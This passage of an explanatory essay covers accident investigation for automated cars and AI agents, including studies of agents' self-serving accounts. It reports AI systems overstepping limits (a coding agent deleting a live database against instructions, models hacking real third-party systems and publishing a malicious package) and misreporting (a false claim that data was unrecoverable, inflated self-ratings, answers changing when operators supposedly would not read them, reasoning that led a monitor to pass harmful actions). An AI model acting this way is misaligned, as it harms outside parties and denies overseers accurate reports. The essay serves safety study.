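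The table still depends on Tesla's version of events. In one of the eight crashes in which another road user hit a robotaxi, an SUV struck the car from behind as it crept forward at 2 mph while giving way. The SUV's driver would normally be at fault, but Electrek asks whether the system's caution contributed to the crash. The SUV's driver did not write a narrative for the federal database, so its readers can't tell whether the driver thought the robotaxi had behaved oddly.

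A company's data can also make an automated system look responsible for a person's error. In July 2025 a remote operator took over a stationary Tesla robotaxi and drove it over a kerb into a metal fence. In January 2026 another drove one into a construction barrier. Tesla identified a remote driver in the relevant data field in only one of its 22 robotaxi reports, for a later crash in Houston, according to Electrek (2026). In the others, it left the field blank or listed an operator inside the car. A researcher who used only that field and the system's engagement status could have blamed the software for the two earlier crashes.

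### Comparing company accounts with independent records

No published study appears to have measured self-exonerating bias in these narratives directly. Much of the research on California's collision reports uses the companies' descriptions as its data, so it cannot test whether they are fair. A direct test would take a random sample of reports, obtain police reports or video for the same crashes, and have reviewers who did not know the company's name list the facts each account left out, for and against the system.

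Some studies check whether companies report events at all. Cooper and colleagues, in *Underreporting of Robotic Surgery Complications*, searched court records and news stories for injuries and deaths from robotic surgery, then looked for matching reports to the FDA. They found eight cases with missing, late or otherwise faulty reports, against 245 events in the FDA's database. The eight cases show that the database is incomplete, but not by how much, because few injuries lead to a lawsuit or a news story.

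In its Autopilot investigation, NHTSA drew similar conclusions from Tesla's narratives and from video and logs. This is only weak evidence in the companies' favour, because the narratives mostly covered different crashes from the video and logs.

Insurance claims are useful because the people who file them want money from the company and have no reason to protect it. In *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?*, Di Lillo and colleagues (2024) examined liability claims against the robotaxi company Waymo over 25.3 million miles. They found nine claims for property damage and two for injury, while human drivers would be expected to produce about 78 and 26 over the same distance. The researchers worked for Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, so the study was not independent, but Waymo could not easily improve these figures by careful wording. Waymo also publishes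 its crash data, mileage and methods, so outsiders can repeat its calculations.

### Why fault rates are hard to compare

Human drivers do not report many of their crashes to police. NHTSA researchers have estimated that about 60% of crashes that cause only property damage, and about a third of those that cause injury, go unreported. Companies that run automated fleets, by contrast, have sensors, staff and a legal duty to report, and their records include contacts as slight as a mirror touching a parked truck.

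Suppose human drivers have 100 minor crashes over a certain distance and report 40 of them to the police, while an automated fleet has 60 over the same distance and reports them all. The official records would show 50% more crashes for the fleet, although it had 40% fewer. The error could be larger for crashes that were the driver's own fault. Someone who backs into a post has little reason to call the police, whereas someone whose car has been hit may need a police report for an insurance claim.

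The 2025 amendment creates a different problem for automated driving systems, because it dropped the reporting requirement for many minor crashes in which another vehicle hits the automated car. In a hypothetical set of 100 crashes, the automated car hits something in 40 and another vehicle hits it in 60. If 30 of those 60 are now too minor to report, the share of reported crashes in which the automated car did the hitting rises from 40% to 57% (40 out of 70), although its driving has not changed. Comparisons of reports from before and after June 2025 would have to correct for this.

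Federal reports also lack the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. NHTSA describes the order as an early-warning system that it did not design for comparing companies. Companies can make such comparisons possible by publishing their mileage, but those with good results have more reason to publish. The available rates may therefore make the industry as a whole look safer than it is.

Older data may also list the wrong type of system. NHTSA says companies sometimes classified Level 2 systems as automated driving systems, or the reverse, and that it is working with them to correct the errors. These errors affect the totals, and they also affect judgements of fault because the driver's duties depend on the level of automation.

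## How AI agents explain their own failures

An AI agent can write its own account of a failure, whereas a car cannot explain why it failed to brake, so its maker's staff write the narrative of a crash. Suppose a shop owner tells an agent to free up space on a server overnight and finds the customer records gone in the morning. When the owner asks what happened, the agent replies that it mistook the records for old backups, that this was its fault, and that it is sorry. Each part of the reply could be true, but the agent composed it hours after the deletion, in answer to a question.

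### Three records of one failure

The shop owner may have three kinds of text to work with.

| Record | When it appears | What writes it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool log | As the agent acts | The software that carries out the agent's commands | Which commands ran, in what order, and what came back |
| Written reasoning | Before an action | The language model | What the model put into words before acting |
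| Later explanation | After someone asks | The language model | Claims the owner can check, and a proposed reason |

The tool log is the best evidence that the agent deleted the records, because the model doesn't write it. But the log doesn't show why the agent deleted them. A model may take a harmful action for benign reasons, and the essay *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* calls finding out the model's reasons "model forensics".

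An agent's written reasoning, which researchers call the chain of thought, can help explain a failure. It comes before the action and is part of the text from which the model generates the action, so it can influence what the agent does. But the AI company Anthropic cautioned in a September 2026 assessment that language models do not always write down everything they are "thinking".

When an AI agent mistakenly deletes a folder of records and the owner asks why, the language model receives the conversation so far, including the question, and generates an answer that fits. This process does not guarantee that the answer matches the computation that selected the folder. The model may be inferring a likely reason from the log, as an outsider would.

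The model may also have less information than an outside observer. When a conversation grows too long, the software that runs the agent often replaces the earlier parts with a summary. In one long run, Anthropic's researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The share of answers that acknowledged this possibility rose from almost zero to about 40% after one of these summaries.

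### One failure, two roles

*Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model gives the same cause for a failure whether it plays the agent that failed or an outside auditor. People sometimes excuse themselves and fault others in such comparisons, though the experiments with human operators found only modest effects.

The researchers had the language model GPT-5.1 write 200 accounts of failures, each with one plausible cause inside the agent and another outside it. One coding case depended on what a user meant by "clean up". Half the accounts involved a person and an agent, and the other half involved a planning agent and an agent that carried out the plan. Six models read every account twice, with only the assigned role changed between readings, and each time had to choose either an internal or an external cause.

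The table gives the results for the 100 accounts that involved a person.

| Model | Blamed the agent only as observer | Blamed the agent only as actor | Blamed the agent in both roles | Blamed an outside cause in both roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5 | 1 | 94 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 22 | 1 | 72 | 5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 17 | 1 | 79 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13 | 2 | 83 | 2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 29 | 4 | 51 | 16 |
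| QwQ-32B | 18 | 3 | 74 | 5 |

The first column of results counts the cases in which a model cleared itself as the actor but blamed the agent as the observer. Qwen3-4B, a small model, did this in 29 cases. Overall, it blamed the agent 80 times as the observer and 55 times as the actor. If models changed their answers at random, the first two columns would be about equal. Chance could easily produce GPT-5.1's split of five to one, but not the splits of the other five models.

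In the accounts with two agents, each model had 23 to 31 cases out of 100 in which it cleared itself of blame only when it was the actor. GPT-5.1 had 23 such cases, so it was less consistent here than in the first set.

The test can show that a model is inconsistent, but not which of its answers is wrong, because the researchers deliberately wrote accounts with no correct answer. When Qwen3-4B blames a vague instruction in the actor role but careless work in the observer role, its answer as actor may be the better one. A model that gives the same answer in both roles could still be wrong both times. The models also could not answer "both", so one with no clear preference might have answered according to its role.

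GPT-5.1 may be an example of this. It was the most consistent model, and it blamed the agent in both roles in 94 of the 100 cases, although the accounts were written so that the user's instructions could plausibly be a cause too. In the accounts with two agents, it did so in only 42. The two sets of accounts differed in other ways, but Li and colleagues also observed that models tended to side with the user. An agent may therefore accept too much blame when the other party is a person. If the shop owner's instruction was ambiguous, the agent's apology would hide that, just as a driver's confession can stop investigators from asking why the car did not slow down.

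Li and colleagues also built tests with known answers. A program retrieved evidence for a question, and a language model used it to answer. If the evidence lacked a necessary fact, the cause of failure lay outside the answering model. If the evidence was sufficient and the answer was still wrong, the model's reasoning was at fault. Three widely available models classified each case as missing evidence, faulty reasoning or a correct answer, and they were right only 34% to 56% of the time.

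These tests were a better measure of diagnostic skill than of bias. When the researchers compared two roles, they told the actor to be defensive, so the gap between roles does not show how a model would behave without that instruction. They also trained a small model to argue from one role, challenge that argument using the evidence, and reach a single conclusion. Its accuracy rose to 71% on one set of questions and 61% on the other.

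Most of the models in both experiments judged failures they had not produced. GPT-5.1 had invented the ambiguous accounts, and another model had generated the answers with known errors. Telling a model that it is the actor may have a different effect from having it act.

### How models rate their own work

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether models judge an action differently when they have taken it themselves. Ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did tasks such as writing code and handling email. The models rated their actions either in the same response or in the next turn, and these ratings were compared with ratings of the same actions in a new conversation, where the user supplied them. Models generally rated actions as safer and more correct when they had just taken them, although the effect did not appear for every model in every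 setting.

In one coding test, the researchers could check a model's ratings by running each piece of code against a set of software tests. They measured how well the ratings separated passing code from failing code using AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen piece of passing code receives a higher rating than a randomly chosen piece of failing code, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and random ratings would score 0.5.

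The model scored 0.99 when it rated the code in a fresh conversation, 0.92 when it rated its code in the turn after writing it, and 0.89 when it did both in the same response. Given 100 random pairs of good and bad code, it would rank about one pair in the wrong order in a fresh conversation and about 11 in the same response.

The ratings rose mainly for code that failed and changed less for correct code, so a model's ratings of its own work were least reliable when the code failed. This is better evidence of a self-exonerating bias than the two-role test, because the software tests show which ratings were too generous.

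In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 when it saw the action afresh, but at 0 when it had disclosed them itself. Shifts in the opposite direction, with the model rating its own action as riskier, were five to ten times less common. In another test, a model was five times as likely to approve an unsafe code change when the format implied that the change was its own.

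Khullar and colleagues then looked for the cause. Telling a model in a fresh conversation that it had written the code, or that another model had, typically moved its ratings by less than half a point out of ten. The conversational format did not explain the effect either. When a model rated another model's code in the same format, as if it were its own earlier work, the separation stayed at 0.99. The largest effects appeared only when the model had generated the work itself. Letting the model reason more before it answered did not consistently help.

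There were exceptions, such as a set of 200 computer-use scenarios in which ratings shifted even though the model had not produced the actions. The tasks were short and simple, and Khullar and colleagues did not study the long sessions in which agents often work.

How an agent rates its own action affects whether it offers an explanation. If a shop owner's agent rates a deletion it made as safe, it has no reason to mention the deletion in its morning report. A developer who tests the agent on a fixed set of other models' mistakes might also not notice that it misjudges its own, because it may judge the other models' mistakes very well. An investigator who wants a language model's opinion of the deletion would do better to show the log to a fresh copy of the model than to ask the agent that made the deletion.

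Khullar and colleagues cite work by Joglekar and colleagues that trains a model to write a confession after its answer and rewards the confession only for honesty. The model therefore loses no reward by admitting that it broke an instruction. But this does not help with failures the model has not recognised, and the confession comes in the same conversation as the work, which is where Khullar and colleagues found inflated ratings. A model rewarded for honesty could also sincerely give the wrong cause for a failure.

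### Fluent self-criticism

In one experiment, models seldom blamed outside factors for their wrong guesses about who had written a text. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models three handwritten exam answers about happiness and asked them to match the answers to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. The youngest had written the most formal answer, and the oldest had written about hockey tickets. In 603 sessions, Lee then revealed the correct matches and asked the model to explain its choices.

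Only four of the 603 explanations contained language blaming the text or the set-up. This figure overstates how willing the models were to accept blame, because it includes sessions in which the model had matched all three writers correctly and had nothing to excuse. The results for DeepSeek V4, the weakest model, are more useful because it matched all three writers in only three of its 42 sessions under the basic instructions. Across the three versions of the task that ended with an explanation, it blamed outside factors in only three of 114 sessions.

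DeepSeek V4 wrote the most self-critical explanations. Of its 114 explanations, 68 used a word such as "stereotype" or "stereotyping", and 108 opened by thanking the user. But under the basic instructions, it had the lowest accuracy of the six models, at 23%, when random guessing would have been right a third of the time. It also had the highest average confidence, at 88%. Claude Fable 5, which was right 94% of the time, used such a word in 18 of its 96 explanations.

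These results show that a thoughtful apology is a poor guide to whether a model's judgements are good, but not that the apology is false. DeepSeek V4 may have relied on stereotypes, in which case the model that made the error most often was right to mention it most often. Lee could not independently check why a model chose a particular match. Each session was separate, so the model had no chance to apply what it had written.

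The experiment is also a limited analogy for accidents in other ways. It used only three texts, a keyword search identified the blame and self-criticism, and nobody was harmed. The model also had the correct answers when it explained itself, which left little room for denial. An agent explaining the loss of customer records can dispute much more, such as what the owner had asked for and whether a backup existed.

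### What agents wrote about real incidents

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported on social media that an AI coding agent from the company Replit had deleted his live database despite his instruction to make no further changes. By his account, the agent admitted the deletion, wrote that it had "panicked", and told him that he could not restore the data, but he then restored it.

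Lemkin could check the database to confirm that the agent had deleted data, and when he tried recovering the data, he disproved the agent's claim that this was impossible. He had no comparable way to check its claim that it had panicked. Panic is a human state, and a model that has learned from human writing might use the word because people often explain rash acts that way. An investigator could therefore accept the agent's admission that it deleted the data but still doubt its stated motive. The false claim about recovery made the damage sound worse than it was, so it did not excuse the agent.

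A year later, Anthropic found that its Claude models had broken into outside organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In the tests, a model had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's network. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which is how well the models' conduct matches what their developers intend. It argued that the models had mistaken real systems for parts of the exercise. Its main evidence was the models' own written reasoning, which often described the systems as part of the exercise.

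Anthropic revised this explanation in September, after further tests and the discovery of a fourth incident. It regretted making strong claims about the models' beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now attributed the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify carrying on, and partly to recklessness.

| Model | What it wrote during the test | What Anthropic later reported |
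|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | The internet it had reached was a simulation | Fresh copies of the model judged 79% of the same system responses to be from real systems; its reasoning during the test clearly did so for about 1% |
| Internal research model | It was in a sealed replica of the internet | Fresh copies judged 66% of the evidence to point to the real internet; its reasoning during the test did so for 31% |
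| Claude Opus 4.7 | The target was real but part of the exercise | The company had no connection with the exercise, and the model almost never questioned its permission |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The machines belonged to the exercise | They belonged to third parties; the model had tried eight times to give up the task |

The logs established what the models had done, including that Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package in a public code library and that 15 outside systems had installed it. Anthropic found no attempt by any of the models to conceal their actions. But the models misinterpreted what they saw, and someone who read only their reasoning would have gotten the misinterpretation along with the facts.

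Anthropic had in fact told the models that they had no internet access, which was their best excuse. Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as planned. By the counterfactual test, the misconfiguration was therefore a cause, and so was each model's decision to continue, since the model could have stopped.

The misconfiguration also cannot explain what happened in separate tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

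Anthropic was assessing its own product and relied heavily on language models to classify the results. But the September account is more critical of the models than the July one, the opposite of what one would expect if the company simply wanted to protect its product. The company also released the Mythos 5 transcript and agreed to give METR, an independent evaluation organisation, access to its records and staff for a separate investigation.

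### How the question changed the answer

Anthropic's researchers also questioned the models about the incidents. They cut a transcript off at a chosen point, inserted a question and collected many answers. The answers changed with the wording, and an open question such as "What's going on?" often produced a different answer from a direct question about whether the model had reached the real internet.

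Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of its answers to one set of questions. When the researchers described the answer as a private note that the test's operators would not read, the figure rose to 27%. This is some evidence that the model's answers depended on the expected reader. When the model admitted some chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. It withdrew the admission in 56% of those cases and stopped or limited its actions in 7%.

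Opus 4.7 conceded more readily when questioned. When researchers asked whether it had permission to access the company's system, it said yes in 75% of samples. When they then asked who had granted the permission and whether it covered a real company's system, the model acknowledged every time that the permission did not.

The internal research model also conceded, at least in part, every time the researchers suggested that its reasoning had been biased. These admissions fit the other evidence, but the questions were leading. In one, the researchers told the model that it had explained away the signs of a real system, then asked whether that was biased. A model that tends to agree with its questioner might have said yes even if its reasoning had been fair. For the same reason, the shop owner would learn more by asking "What did you do with the folder, and what had you read about it?" than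 "Why were you so careless?"

### Whether the written reasoning explains the action

An explanation of an action is faithful if it gives the considerations that actually produced the action. One way to test this is to change a consideration and see whether the action changes. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 this way by re-running it from chosen points in its transcript with edited evidence.

In about 11% of the unedited re-runs, the model wrote that the target might be real just before committing to publishing the malicious package. With stronger signs of a real system, it did so in 88%. But it went ahead with publishing about 45% of the time in both conditions. If the model had been acting on a belief that everything was simulated, weakening that belief should have made it publish less often.

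The stated belief still mattered, however. When the researchers told the model explicitly, in an added line, that the system was on the public internet, it never continued on its original route, although in 22% of these runs it looked for a simulated way to publish the package. The model may have been treating any remaining doubt as permission to proceed.

The re-runs also suggested an influence that was missing from the model's own account. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time if it was the latest thing the model had read, but only 40% if it came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that the model's own recent activity made it more likely to continue. The written reasoning would not necessarily reveal such an effect, even if it was not meant to mislead.

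Re-running a model can also correct an overly favourable account of its behaviour, because a single log can't establish what the model usually does. In July, Anthropic had noted with cautious optimism that the internal research model stopped once it recognised a real company. The log recorded this accurately, but when the researchers re-ran the model from that point for up to ten further actions, it backed off in only 5.5% of runs.

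Anthropic also used tools that try to translate a model's internal activity into words. Mythos 5 explicitly described its surroundings as simulated for 234 actions, and for 44 of those, one of the tools produced text suggesting that the surroundings were real. The tool can invent things, so Anthropic treated this as weak evidence that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. It found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being dishonest.

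### When another model reads the account

Agents can produce far more text than people can read, so companies use other language models to check it for problems. The reviewing model may accept the agent's version of events. Anthropic tested one of its monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor flagged about 1% of the agent's actions when the transcript included the agent's reasoning, and about 50% when researchers removed the reasoning but left the instructions, the commands and their results. Repeated statements in the reasoning that the environment was simulated had led the monitor to treat the activity as permitted.

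Removing the reasoning from what a monitor reviews does not always help. With the reasoning, the same monitor would have caught the internal research model's incident, but probably only because that model had recognised the harm and accurately described it. The monitor did not flag the incident when given only the commands and results.

The two results suggest reading the log and forming a view of what the agent did before reading its reasoning. The shop owner could list the files the agent opened before the deletion. If it never opened the customer records, it could easily have mistaken them for old backups. If it had opened them and read the customers' names, the deletion would need another explanation.

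## How to investigate when either side may be wrongly blamed

Investigators should collect evidence in the order in which it could be lost or influenced. Reading an AI agent's commands before its explanation is one case of this rule. Britain's Department for Transport expects its future inspectors of automated vehicles to secure the scene, gather evidence, take statements, analyse the evidence and then make recommendations (*Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, 2025). Most of these stages need extra checks when a person and an automated system may each be wrongly blamed.

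### Securing the evidence

The first task is to keep the data on the devices from changing. If the car's computers are off, they should stay off until a specialist has copied their memory with equipment that cannot write to it. Switching them on could overwrite deleted files, which was the danger with the Autopilot computer from Key Largo. A server that is still running needs different handling because losing power would erase some of its memory.

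The specialist should also calculate a hash, a short code that changes if any of the data change, for both the original and the copy. If the hashes differ, or if the device's start-up record shows that someone switched it on after the crash, investigators can no longer assume that the data are unchanged since the crash.

Investigators need to act quickly because the system involved in an accident may hold the only copy of some data. In May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a truck's trailer near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) explains that the car continuously saved data to a memory card but uploaded them to Tesla only occasionally, so anything recorded since the last upload was only on the car. The NTSB learned the circumstances of the crash more than seven weeks after it happened,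 when NHTSA opened a defect investigation.

Investigators should ask for the maker's copy of the data even if the car's copy looks complete, since each may fill gaps in the other. They should also ask for the deletion record, which shows what the company erased, when, and under which rule or on whose instruction. A company that replies "We have no such data" may never have received the data, may have deleted them on schedule, or may have searched in the wrong place. It is a warning sign if the reply does not say which servers and identifiers the staff searched, or if the car holds confirmation of an upload that the company cannot find.

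Investigators may have only weeks to obtain records of what an AI agent did. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reports that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered to store nothing for some approved customers, unless the law required it.

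The agent's memory needs preserving too. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on agents that update their stored notes, skills and tools from experience. An item can be harmless when stored but cause trouble later, when the agent uses it for something else. Suppose the shop owner's agent wrote in March that a folder "looks old", and in June treated the note as permission to delete the folder. If the agent keeps working after the deletion, it may rewrite the note. The owner should stop the agent and copy its memory, then check whether any of the memory files changed after the incident.

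### Interviewing people before they see the log

An investigator should interview the driver before showing them the log. Once the driver has heard that they turned the wheel 1.2 seconds before impact, nobody can tell whether they remember this or are repeating it. A driver's unprompted account is separate evidence, and if it matches a detail in the log that the driver could know only from memory, both become more believable.

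The investigator can begin with an open request for the driver to describe the journey, then ask how the driver understood the system. In a second interview, the investigator can show the driver the log and ask about any differences. The file should contain both accounts, because a driver whose story changes may have corrected a mistaken memory or simply adopted the log's version. The same order works for the manufacturer's engineers. The investigator can ask them how the system should behave when a pedestrian crosses the road at dusk before telling them what it did.

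Decimal places or engineering terms in a driver's account suggest that the driver has already seen or heard data from the log. This can happen even if the investigator made no mistake. After the crash in Katy, for example, a Tesla executive published details of the accelerator data within three days. Investigators can then only ask what the driver has read and heard, and put less weight on details that match the log.

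Some people refuse to be interviewed. The truck driver at Williston turned down the NTSB's requests, so investigators reconstructed his day from logbooks and phone records. The records showed 15 phone conversations while he was driving that day and no phone activity at the time of the crash, but they could not show whether he saw the Tesla coming.

### One timeline for both sides

The next step is to put everything on one timeline that shows who could act at each moment, who did, and what each could perceive. A list of actions alone is unfair to whichever side's mistakes were better recorded.

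Every record has its own clock, so investigators should align the records on an event that all of them captured, usually the impact, and note the margin of error. They also need to know how each signal was recorded. The Williston car stored some signals at a fixed rate and others only when they changed, so a gap means missing data only in the fixed-rate signals. The car also stamped each entry with the time it reached the storage unit, which could be slightly later than the event. If the timeline shows a car slowing before anything acted on the brakes, or if the order of two important events depends on the margin of error, investigators need to align the clocks more accurately.

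If an error in a signal would change the finding, investigators should then check that signal against a source its author does not control. Street video can confirm whether a car's brake lights were on and how fast it was going, based on the time it took to pass two fixed points. It is harder to confirm whether the automated system was on, unless a camera filmed the dashboard. It is harder still to confirm what the software detected, because often only the maker's log records it.

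Two records can also agree because they share a source. If the maker's log and the event data recorder both take their speed from the same wheel sensors, a faulty sensor will put the same error in both. A file may also be unrelated to the accident. The Williston car's memory card held camera images, but these had no timestamps and turned out to come from an earlier event.

### The crash at dusk, second by second

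Suppose the invented car was travelling at 40 mph, about 59 feet a second, and the maker's full log survived. A shop camera filmed the street, and a cabin camera filmed the driver.

| Seconds before impact | Control data | Perception data | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.0 | System on; driver's last touch on the wheel | Driver looks down at the screen | |
| 4.0 | No change | Man comes into the car's view; software lists nothing | Shop camera shows him stepping off the kerb |
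| 3.3 | No change | Software lists a stationary object of unknown type | |
| 3.1 | No change | No change | Site test: an attentive driver could first see him here |
| 2.4 | No change | Software identifies a pedestrian in the car's path and requests hard braking; a false-alarm filter holds the request for 1.5 seconds | |
| 1.7 | No change | Driver looks up | |
| 1.2 | Driver turns the wheel; system switches off | Switching off cancels the braking request | |
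| 0.9 | No braking | The filter would have released the request here | |
| 0 | Impact; system off | | Shop camera shows no brake lights |

An investigator with only the control data would see a driver who did nothing for almost eight seconds and then reacted too late. At 59 feet per second, the car needs about 77 feet to stop under hard braking at 0.7 g, or 22.5 feet per second squared (59²/(2 × 22.5)). Without braking, it covers that distance in 1.3 seconds, so by the time the driver turned the wheel, braking could no longer have prevented the collision. The investigator would naturally conclude that the driver failed to supervise the car and that the system was off at impact.

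The perception data change this finding. They show that the software identified the danger more than a second before it was too late to stop, but the filter prevented it from braking. The driver then turned the wheel, which cancelled the braking request 0.3 seconds before the brakes would have come on. The investigator can estimate how much the filter and the steering each mattered by changing one at a time.

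| Change | Estimated result |
|---|---|
| The car brakes as soon as the software requests it | Stops about 64 feet short of the man |
| The driver is watching and brakes 1.5 seconds after first being able to see him | Stops about 17 feet short |
| The driver is watching but takes 2 seconds to brake | Hits him at about 16 mph |
| Turning the wheel does not cancel the request | Hits him at about 22 mph |

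The new finding has at least three parts: the filter delayed the braking, the driver was not watching, and the design let a late swerve cancel the emergency braking. It doesn't clear the driver, who could probably have stopped the car by watching the road. The company could even hold the swerve against the driver, because it cancelled braking that would have almost halved the speed at impact. But frightened people often swerve, so engineers should have expected this and decided what the brakes would do.

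Perception data do not always help the driver. If the log had shown that the man was hidden behind a van until 1.5 seconds before impact, the case against both of them would have been weaker.

### Testing what would have prevented the accident

The figures in the second table came from simple arithmetic, and a real investigation should test them. The most direct way is to take an identical car with the same software version to the site at the same time of day and use a dummy. Investigators tested a similar car after the crash near Spring, Texas, and visited the Tempe site at night. Site tests are also the only way to find out when a person could have seen the man, since a camera may pick up more or less at dusk than the human eye.

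Investigators can test dangerous manoeuvres and small software changes more easily in simulation, by feeding the recorded sensor data into the version of the software that was running in the accident. They should first run the simulation with the data and software unchanged. If this run does not reproduce the original detections and their timing, the simulation is missing something, and its results for changed conditions mean little. This check matters most when the simulator belongs to the system's maker.

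A proposed repair also needs testing on ordinary driving. Removing the false-alarm filter would have saved the man, but it might make cars brake hard for shadows and cause rear-end collisions. The crash shows that the filter contributed to the death. To decide whether the filter was a bad design, investigators would need to know how many false alarms it prevented and whether a shorter delay would have worked as well.

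For an AI agent, the equivalent test is a controlled replay. In *CARE*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) describe one used for AI customer-service agents at a food-delivery business. Where feasible, they replay a confirmed failure and vary the model, its instructions, and its tools and surrounding software separately. They blame the model only if the error recurs with the same context and working tools. They also warn against blaming a change, such as a new set of instructions, just because it happened at about the same time as the failure.

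In the shop owner's case, an investigator might restore the server from a backup and run each version 100 times, because the same agent can act differently on each run. The results might look like this:

| What the investigator changes | Runs in which the agent deletes the customer records |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 62 |
| The model | 58 |
| The instructions: the owner names the folders to delete | 9 |
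| The tool: the file list shows when each file was last used | 14 |

Changing the model made a difference of only four runs, which could easily be chance. The vague instruction and the unhelpful file list each had a large effect.

Changing one thing at a time can also miss two causes when either was enough on its own. Suppose the owner's instruction alone would have made the agent delete the records, and so would a misleading folder name. If investigators fixed only one of them, the agent would still delete the records, so neither would appear to be a cause. Investigators should therefore also fix suspected causes in pairs.

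Besides the conversation, a replay needs the items Ezell and colleagues list: the exact model version, its settings, the random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's chance choices), the surrounding code and the state of each tool before, during and after the event. The investigator also has to restore the agent's memory to its state before the deletion. If the unchanged agent deletes the records in none of the 100 runs, the investigator may have failed to restore one of these conditions. The original failure may also have been a rare event, which would still matter to a company whose agents do a million such jobs.

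### Leaving room for several causes, or none

The form where investigators record their findings should allow "several causes" and "unknown" as answers. If it has only one box for the cause, investigators have to choose between the driver and the car, even when the tests show that correcting the fault in either would have prevented the crash.

The NTSB used both kinds of finding at Williston. It found that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to give way, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on the automation. It also found that Autopilot's design contributed to that overreliance by allowing long periods without attention. The system had been on for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes and had detected the car driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds. But the NTSB did not determine why the car driver was inattentive. A blood test showed that the truck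 driver had used marijuana, but the NTSB could not establish from the available evidence whether he was impaired.

Jiang and colleagues also keep a "multi-cause or unknown" label for failures whose cause they cannot isolate. Before that stage, an independent reviewer may judge a suspected failure "inconclusive", which then counts as neither a failure nor a pass. Their failure rate is therefore a lower limit, provided the failures they confirm are real.

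A finding of "unknown" can be abused, because a company that lost the relevant data would benefit if every gap in the evidence led to one. The report should state which evidence would have settled the question, who held it, and what happened to it. A large number of unknowns about one maker's machines, or about one type of signal, is also a finding.

### How investigators mislead themselves

Investigators know the outcome of an accident, and this affects how they judge what came before it. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who had been told the outcome of a historical event rated it as more likely than people who had not been told. They were also largely unaware that knowing the outcome had influenced them. An investigator watching video of a crash at dusk already knows that the shape at the edge of the frame is a man about to cross. The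 driver and the software each had to pick him out from signs, shadows and parked cars. Hindsight can therefore lead investigators to judge both unfairly, although people may find it easier to imagine how a driver could have missed him than how a program could.

One safeguard is to judge each decision only on the information available at the time. Jiang and colleagues do this by cutting a failed conversation at the first wrong decision and separating what the model had seen by then from what reviewers learned later. For the driver, that moment was the glance at the screen nine seconds before impact, when the road was still clear. Investigators have to decide whether it was reasonable to look away for that long at all, without relying on the fact that the man later appeared.

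Investigators also tend to focus too much on the last human action, because it is close to the harm and easy to picture, and because changing it would usually have prevented the accident. People in an office settled the filter's design months earlier, and their names may not appear in the file. Investigators can correct for this by working backwards to ask what made each action likely, and by giving each design decision its own line on the timeline.

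A further bias comes from the investigation method. *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel, 2009) examined eight accident investigation manuals and argued that the causes an investigation finds reflect its manual's assumptions about how accidents happen. An investigator with a checklist of driver errors will find driver errors, and one who specialises in software will find a bug, since most large programs have some. The causes found tend to become the list of things to fix, so whatever the manual left out remains unchanged.

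This criticism applies to newer methods too. Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of AI agent incidents into system factors, such as training and standing instructions; contextual factors, such as a vague request or a faulty tool; and cognitive errors, such as overlooking a warning. Using these categories would lead the shop owner to examine the file list as well as the agent. But in their model the cognitive error comes last, closest to the harm, and a hurried investigator could stop there, as others have stopped at pilot error. Ezell and colleagues say that their list is incomplete and that investigators should be able to add factors.

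### Checks on the investigators

Blind analysis hides information that could sway a judgement without being evidence for it. Jiang and colleagues give a precise condition. If ξ is the evidence about a case and μ is the accompanying information, such as which model was involved or whether someone had already complained, a judgement h must satisfy

h(ξ, μ) = h(ξ, μ′)

for any alternative μ′. In other words, changing the label must never change the verdict. They try to guarantee this by keeping the labels out of what the reviewers see. Their published comparisons test how best to retrain the agent, so they do not show how much the blinding improves the verdicts. The reviewers are also language models, run by a company that is examining its own service.

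Parts of an accident investigation can still be done blind, even though the wreckage reveals the outcome. One analyst could mark when the pedestrian becomes visible in the video without knowing when the driver looked up. Another could time the driver's glances without knowing what the software had detected. Neither would then be tempted to move a borderline moment by half a second to fit a theory. The lead investigator would still need the whole picture, so blinding protects individual measurements from bias better than the final judgement.

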